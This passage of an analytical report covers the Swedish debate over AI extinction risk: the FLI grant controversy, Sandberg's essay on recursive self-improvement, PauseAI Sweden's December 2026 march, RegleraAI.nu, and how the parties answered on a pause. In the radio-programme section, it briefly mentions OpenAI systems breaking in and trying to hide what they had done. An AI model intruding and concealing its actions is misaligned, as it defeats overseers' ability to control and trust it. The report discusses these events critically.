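The institute responded five days after the article with *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). It confirmed the letter but called it a non-binding statement of intent, issued at the fourth of seven steps towards a grant. It said it had first thought Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-centre paper critical of the establishment, and one of the few in Sweden to oppose nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. Further checks in the autumn showed that the paper supported "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. The institute said it had rejected the application in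 November, before any journalist contacted it. It regretted its poor initial vetting and promised more thorough checks. It also said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote.

Expo had found one link between Tegmark and the site, his brother Per Shapiro, a journalist who wrote for it. The institute denied nepotism, saying that Shapiro had worked unpaid, that the application requested no money for him, and that he did not plan to be involved with the site again.

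The institute and Expo agree that the institute wrote a letter about the grant and never paid any money, but they differ on how firm the commitment was. The institute says it never offered the grant, which would have been the sixth step. Expo reported that the institute would pay once the foundation proved it had registered, which leaves no obvious room for further checks. But the county registered the foundation on 20 October and no money arrived, which fits the institute's version better. Tegmark's first answer to Expo was incomplete, since the institute had told a Scandinavian foundation in August that it intended to fund it, even if it had dropped the plan by December. He later told VICE World News that the institute had not known about the site's extremism when it first considered the application.

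Neither account contains evidence that he shared the site's views. The episode looks like careless vetting, and the institute wasn't the only funder whose vetting Nya Dagbladet passed. According to Expo, the site received about $30,000 in Swedish public grants in 2021, after being refused the year before.

### Sandberg's essay for the engineering academy

In September 2026, the Swedish IT security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden introduced Sandberg, now at the Institute for Futures Studies, as someone who sees the problems with AI but, unlike many people, feels positive about it. The episode was titled *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026*.

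On 16 November IVA, the academy that had honoured Tegmark, published Sandberg's essay *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"). The essay, part of a project on what kind of technological nation Sweden should be in 2035, is about recursive self-improvement. Sandberg reasons that if AI can do what people do, it can also program AI, so people should be able to use it to build better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the resulting "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Few people took the idea seriously for decades because AI could barely program. Then language models went from completing lines of code to writing mediocre programs, then working ones, then entire projects.

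Sandberg explains the danger with the same theory of AI goals as Bostrom and Häggström, and holds that most goals do great harm when a powerful system pursues them far enough. He thinks recursive self-improvement shortens the period in which people can still outwit the machines and encourages a winner-takes-all race. Companies and countries that feel they must win then have a strong motive to cut corners on safety. He adds that some risks don't depend on superintelligence, because terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states already use AI. He also mentions working viruses designed by AI, though those in the study he links to infect bacteria, not people.

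Sandberg thinks AI leaders mean it when they warn about AI. He observes that people in politics and ordinary finance assume nobody means what they say, so they look for a hidden purpose in these warnings. He grants that many of the leaders are shrewd operators, but he thinks superintelligence is their actual goal, even if outsiders don't believe that either. He also discussed the same fear with futurists in the 1990s and at Oxford in the 2000s, before the companies existed. His evidence is stronger on the goal than on the fear, because a company that spends heavily on automating AI research clearly wants more powerful AI but isn't necessarily afraid of it.

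To show how far the process has gone, Sandberg writes that AI-led research projects at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rose from 1% in January 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 26% is right, but the share started at under 1% in February, and it measures research and development work, not projects. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), "led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded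 the degree of automation, so Anthropic's own product was judging its own contribution.

Sandberg also says that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as in October 2025, and links to an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and its estimate is much less certain than the essay suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

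These corrections don't undermine Sandberg's main point. AI is doing much more of the work of building AI, and progress has probably sped up as a result. An intelligence explosion would also require each generation of AI to speed up the next by enough to keep the process going, and a single doubling can't show that.

Sandberg asks Swedish decision-makers to take the AI leaders' warnings seriously and plan for a radically different world in which AI builds better AI. A government could start planning without first settling how likely extinction is.

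### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Two months earlier, the journalist Mikael Gullström had taken the opposite view of the AI companies' motives in *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), published on the business site Dagens PS. Gullström (2026) noted that Anthropic's researchers were warning of human extinction in the same week that the company was preparing a record stock market listing. He didn't think this was a coincidence. In his view, the warnings are a sales pitch that the media, himself included, fall for every time.

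His main example is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. Gullström found the precision suspicious: "Not nine, not eleven" (in translation). He compared it with the price targets that analysts set for shares. In August 2025 a Swedish investment site listed the 44 shares that analysts expected to rise most, by 59% on average. A year later none had reached its target, and as a group they had fallen 6% while the market rose 16%.

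Hubinger's "over 10%" is only a rough lower bound, though. The comparison with share prices is a good reason to distrust confident numbers from people with something to sell. If talk of dangerous power makes a product look valuable, staff estimates could be too high. But even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 1%, the level at which Häggström's taxi passenger refuses the ride.

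The timing is weaker evidence of motive. Good, Bostrom and the futurists Sandberg knew in the 1990s were making the argument before Anthropic existed, so nobody invented it to promote the company's listing. A company could still have adopted an old fear because it was good publicity. It could also sincerely hold that fear and profit from it. Sandberg's account of the race explains why people might build something that frightens them if they expect a rival to build it otherwise.

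Gullström's suspicion matters most for evidence that only the companies can supply. Sandberg relies on Anthropic's own measurements because, he says, it is more open than its competitors. Outsiders can check the argument about AI goals, but they can't inspect Anthropic's task records or read what it removed from METR's report. Neither man's view of the companies' motives settles how dangerous AI is, because the companies could be right or wrong whatever their motives.

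Swedish reviewers have treated Bostrom mainly as a scholar, quoting his work and disputing his premises. Tegmark has been received more like a celebrity, though the engineering academy has honoured him. Sandberg comes closest to being a policy adviser, because the academy invited him to address decision-makers directly, though an academy's invitation carries less weight than the government's.

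## What has PauseAI Sweden done, and how have politicians responded?

PauseAI Sweden is the Swedish branch of a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI, he put his job on hold because he was worried about existential risk from AI, and his first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, activists protested in thirteen countries ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul.

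PauseAI's charter (2026) describes a federation of local groups and chapters that share a message but have a good deal of autonomy. The international organisation doesn't run the Swedish group directly. National groups do their own lobbying and media work, mostly with volunteers, and can apply to the international organisation for small grants. PauseAI suggests that people starting a national group recruit from effective altruism and AI safety groups. Salter, who founded the Swedish branch, already ran the effective altruism group in Stockholm.

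Salter founded the branch between May 2023 and October 2025, when Chalmers introduced him as its founder and leader. In early 2026, the international organisation's list of national chapters named only "Carl" for Sweden. This is presumably Carl Larsson, whom PauseAI's events calendar listed as host of the monthly Swedish meetings on Google Meet. Salter may have handed over the leadership by then, or the two may share it.

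The Swedish group wants the pause to last until developers can make the most advanced AI systems safe, whereas the charter makes binding international safety standards the condition for ending it. A politician who asks when the pause would end could therefore get two answers. Governments might agree on standards before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, or researchers might find a way to control one while governments are still arguing.

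The group campaigns through opinion pieces like Hådén's and, since December 2026, through marches. It also uses its website to urge visitors to email members of the Riksdag, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) ("Several hundred demonstrated in Stockholm for a pause in AI development").

### One organiser's account of the members

Paula Lagos, 19, helped organise the December march. She said in Arbetsvärlden's *Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI* (2026) ("Paula, 19, organises a demonstration against AI") that most of the association's members are middle-aged men who work on AI development. She is the youngest member and does not have a technical job. She joined after watching a documentary about AI just after the September election, which she called a complete eye-opener. She now spends several hours a day on the association.

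This is only her impression after less than three months, but it fits EA Sweden's description of AI safety as heavily male-dominated. If she is right, the members are hard to dismiss as people who fear a technology they don't understand. But Lagos also wants more popular pressure for political change, and middle-aged AI developers are a narrow base for that.

Her own concerns go beyond extinction. She told Arbetsvärlden, which covers working life, that AI would affect every industry, that employers would profit while many people lost their jobs, and that trade unions might have to rethink what representing workers means. She also fears AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity supplies. She finds that her friends mostly choose their education based on today's labour market and don't worry much. She defers to experts on the danger to humanity and stresses that everything she says comes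 from researchers. Some researchers do warn of this danger, but others, including Husfeldt and Jebari, doubt important parts of the argument.

### The march of 5 December

The group called people to Medborgarplatsen, a square in central Stockholm, at noon on Saturday 5 December 2026 for a march through the city. The slogan, in translation, was "Control AI – before it's too late!" Two days earlier, Lagos had promised speeches by several well-known AI researchers. The group argued in its invitation that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to understand, control and democratically govern it, and that a continued race could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

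Up to 800 people gathered to demand that Sweden's new government do more to control the development of AI, according to *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* ("Hundreds demonstrated for an AI pause"), a report in the newspaper Syre (Johansson, 2026). Techkoll's AI-written summary of other outlets' coverage cites the news service Omni for a figure of several hundred, which is compatible with Syre's upper limit of 800.

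Even the lower figure is high for a PauseAI event. About 90 people joined a rally at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, according to the organisers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) ("Before the Digital Summit"). Germany has about eight times as many people as Sweden, and its PauseAI organisation has 15 local groups and regular contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices. A PauseAI rally on 21 November, probably in London, drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). On the day of the Stockholm march, hundreds of people marched in London with two other groups, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

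Stockholm's turnout shows that the Swedish group could bring out far more people than attend the effective altruists' talks and lunches. The comparison between countries is weak evidence of which one worries most, because Stockholm's turnout came from a single afternoon and the Berlin organisers have focused much of their effort on parliament and on an appeal that 153 professors signed.

Arbetsvärlden called the march PauseAI Sweden's first demonstration. But PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists Stockholm among 18 cities where activists planned to protest in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. PauseAI's advertisement for the Stockholm protest, *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, called on the summit's delegates to be "the adults in the room" and asked for international bodies strong enough to enforce agreements on AI. It names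 no local organiser. PauseAI's history confirms that a global protest took place that month but doesn't mention Stockholm, so the Stockholm protest may not have happened. If it did, it may have been a small gathering under the international organisation's name, in which case the 2026 march could still be the Swedish association's first.

### RegleraAI.nu and the September election

Before the march, other activists had taken the demand for a pause into the election. RegleraAI.nu calls itself a single-issue party with no ties to existing parties. Axel Wennström, an AI safety engineer in San Francisco, founded it and leads it with Häggström and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer who won the International Mathematical Olympiad. The party warned voters that the 2026 parliamentary election could be Sweden's last.

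PauseAI Sweden's main demand is that Sweden immediately press the United States and China to pause. It wants an agreement between governments that prohibits the development of superintelligence and halts the "reckless" development (in translation) leading towards it. Sweden could invite other countries to talks, on its own or through the EU, and persuade them to press the United States and China too.

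The party also wants a national AI safety institute, like those in the United States and Britain. It would gather Swedish expertise in one place and let Sweden share the work of safety-testing new AI systems. Sweden could set one up without anyone's permission, and it would be useful even without a treaty, because a government needs people who can judge what a new system can do. The institute would still depend on AI companies for access to their most advanced systems before release, and its tests could miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

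There is some tension between the party's demands and its claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. If that is true, no amount of testing could make one safe, and the ban would have to be permanent. Yet the party approvingly cites the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban that could one day end. PauseAI likewise says in its charter that it does not want a permanent stop. The weaker claim that nobody knows how to control such a system today would support the same policy and allow the ban to end eventually.

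Sweden has separate ballot papers for each party, and RegleraAI.nu asked supporters to help distribute its own. It won no seats in the Riksdag on 13 September. The four opposition parties and Kristersson's former allies took all 349 seats, based on the figures in Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). RegleraAI.nu therefore received less than the 4% of the national vote that guarantees seats.

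### Three Saturdays on Swedish Radio

AI got little attention in the campaign, but Swedish Radio's news desk, Ekot, devoted three Saturday election programmes to it. Heath took part in the first and wrote about the series on the day it ended.

In the programme of 22 August, which was about AI and democracy, Häggström asked the parties to consider a pause. The following week's programme was about jobs and the economy. The presenter, Erika Mårtensson, played a clip of Elon Musk promising fantastic abundance within ten years. Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, replied that people already live in abundance by pre-industrial standards, but that prosperity reached everyone only after decades of child labour in factories. The economist Oskar Nordström Skans pointed to a problem for the welfare state. Sweden relies on taxing work because capital can move abroad, so its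 tax base would shrink just as the need for support grew.

On 5 September, representatives of all eight Riksdag parties came to the studio. Mårtensson asked them to raise a hand if they thought a pause in developing the most powerful systems would be a good idea. Only Anton Bylin of the Green Party raised a hand.

A show of hands doesn't let politicians attach conditions to their answers. As Heath reports the question, it didn't specify that other countries would pause too, which is central to the activists' proposal. A politician who opposed a Swedish or European pause might still have supported a global one. But Häggström had raised the matter two weeks earlier, so the parties had time to form a position, and none of the other seven seems to have offered a treaty as an alternative.

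Mårtensson later asked who wanted a major review of the tax system, in case people work less in future. The Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party raised their hands, and the four parties behind the government did not. The parties split along familiar lines on this question, although nearly all of them had agreed on a pause.

Mårtensson also brought up that summer's break-in by OpenAI's systems, which had tried to hide what they had done. According to Heath, the politicians did not take up the example. Those who talked about security focused on defence, institutes and competitiveness.

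Four days later, the journalist Ivar Arpi (2026) made a similar observation in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* ("The AI revolution demands more than politicians' answers"). He wrote that AI companies themselves were warning that humans could lose control, but the Swedish debate soon turned into a dispute about conditions for business. He added that Swedish politicians wanted to accelerate while the companies were asking for brakes.

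### What can a small country do?

Slottner gave the bluntest answer on the radio, dismissing both the fears and the idea that a Swedish minister could sway China. If researchers were right about a threat to humanity's existence within the coming four-year term, he said, "then the race is already over" (in translation), because development was moving so fast elsewhere. He mentioned that UNESCO's members had agreed on AI guidelines, though it remained to be seen whether dictatorships would follow them.

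Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party instead objected that the United States and China would keep developing AI whatever others did, so a pause would leave the technology to those who don't follow the rules.

This is a good argument against a pause that covers only the cautious countries, but the activists want an agreement that binds the United States and China. Paarup-Petersen could answer that such an agreement will never come, or that a country might sign it and cheat. The advertisement for the 2025 protest addressed cheating to some extent by calling for bodies with the authority to enforce an agreement. But nobody on the Swedish side has explained in any detail how inspectors would detect a secret project, which makes the treaty hard to assess.

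Slottner's point about China raises the question of how much influence Sweden would need for the attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone, that a treaty would halve it, and that Swedish diplomacy raises the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points. The effort then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. Across Sweden's population of about 10.6 million, that would save about 530 lives on average, which would justify a good deal of diplomacy.

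All three numbers are made up for the example, and the one in a thousand is the hardest to defend. Slottner in effect thinks it is close to zero. If Swedish pressure changed nothing, or used up goodwill that Sweden needs for its defence, the argument would fail. But RegleraAI.nu imagines Sweden helping to assemble a group of countries, and a small country has a better chance of doing that than one minister has of persuading Beijing.

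Other European politicians moved in this direction in September. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, co-signed a declaration at the United Nations on controlling the most advanced AI models, as PauseAI Deutschland noted in its press release about the Berlin rally. His digital minister proposed an international AI authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and British members of parliament have introduced a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence. None of this binds American or Chinese companies, but it means that a Swedish government that wanted to press for a treaty would have partners, which was less obvious when Slottner spoke.

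On 4 December, the day before the march, Hådén called for a broad unity government in Sweden, arguing that the AI threats require cooperation across the political blocs. Cooperation could help because a treaty could take longer to negotiate than one government lasts, but it would serve his aims only if the parties also wanted a pause. In September seven of the eight declined to support one, so a unity government might well have opposed it.

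Heath took a position between the activists and the minister. He doesn't think a pause is realistic, and he accepts that Sweden can't decide what gets built in the United States or China. But he doesn't think this justifies ignoring the risk. Sweden can't abolish pandemics, wars or financial crises either, and it still builds the capacity to detect them, limit the damage, defend itself and recover.

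He also objects to describing AI development as a race, which has a finishing line and a winner. He prefers to compare it to electrification, which nobody paused or won. Electrification's effect on society depended on the power companies, safety rules and new professions that developed around it. He took the comparison from Sylvia Schwaag Serger, a member of Sweden's AI commission, who had also said on the radio that AI spreads faster than electricity did and can improve itself.

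Her addition is a problem for Heath's argument, because electricity didn't act on its own or hide what it had done, and Heath himself regards those abilities as the risk that the politicians failed to address. Preparedness works well for dangers that leave a functioning society behind, such as a cyberattack on the power grid or a sudden loss of jobs. It helps much less against extinction, the scenario that worries Häggström, because nobody would be left to recover. Detection and limitation could still help if they came early enough, and here Heath's approach overlaps with RegleraAI.nu's proposal for a safety institute, which people could support even if they disagree about a pause.

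### The new government

The marchers were addressing a government that was one day old. After more than two months of negotiations, the Centre Party had left its talks with the Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens and backed Ulf Kristersson, leader of the Moderates, for another term as prime minister. On 4 December he presented a minority government of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, with 136 seats. According to Xinhua, he promised to invite all the party leaders to regular talks and to seek broad cooperation with the opposition. This falls well short of Hådén's unity government, but the talks would give the parties a regular chance to raise AI.

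The Centre Party's leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, became deputy prime minister and minister for business. According to *Nya näringsministern* ("The new business minister"; Cavling, 2026), she named AI and the climate as the government's most important issues. She was talking about economic growth, which she expects to come from "the cloud" and from space, although giving AI priority sounds like what the activists had asked for.

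Her priorities are consistent with what her party told voters. Paarup-Petersen had rejected a pause three months earlier, and the Centre Party now runs the ministry that deals with AI companies as businesses. The Greens, whose representative was the only one to raise a hand for a pause, are in opposition.
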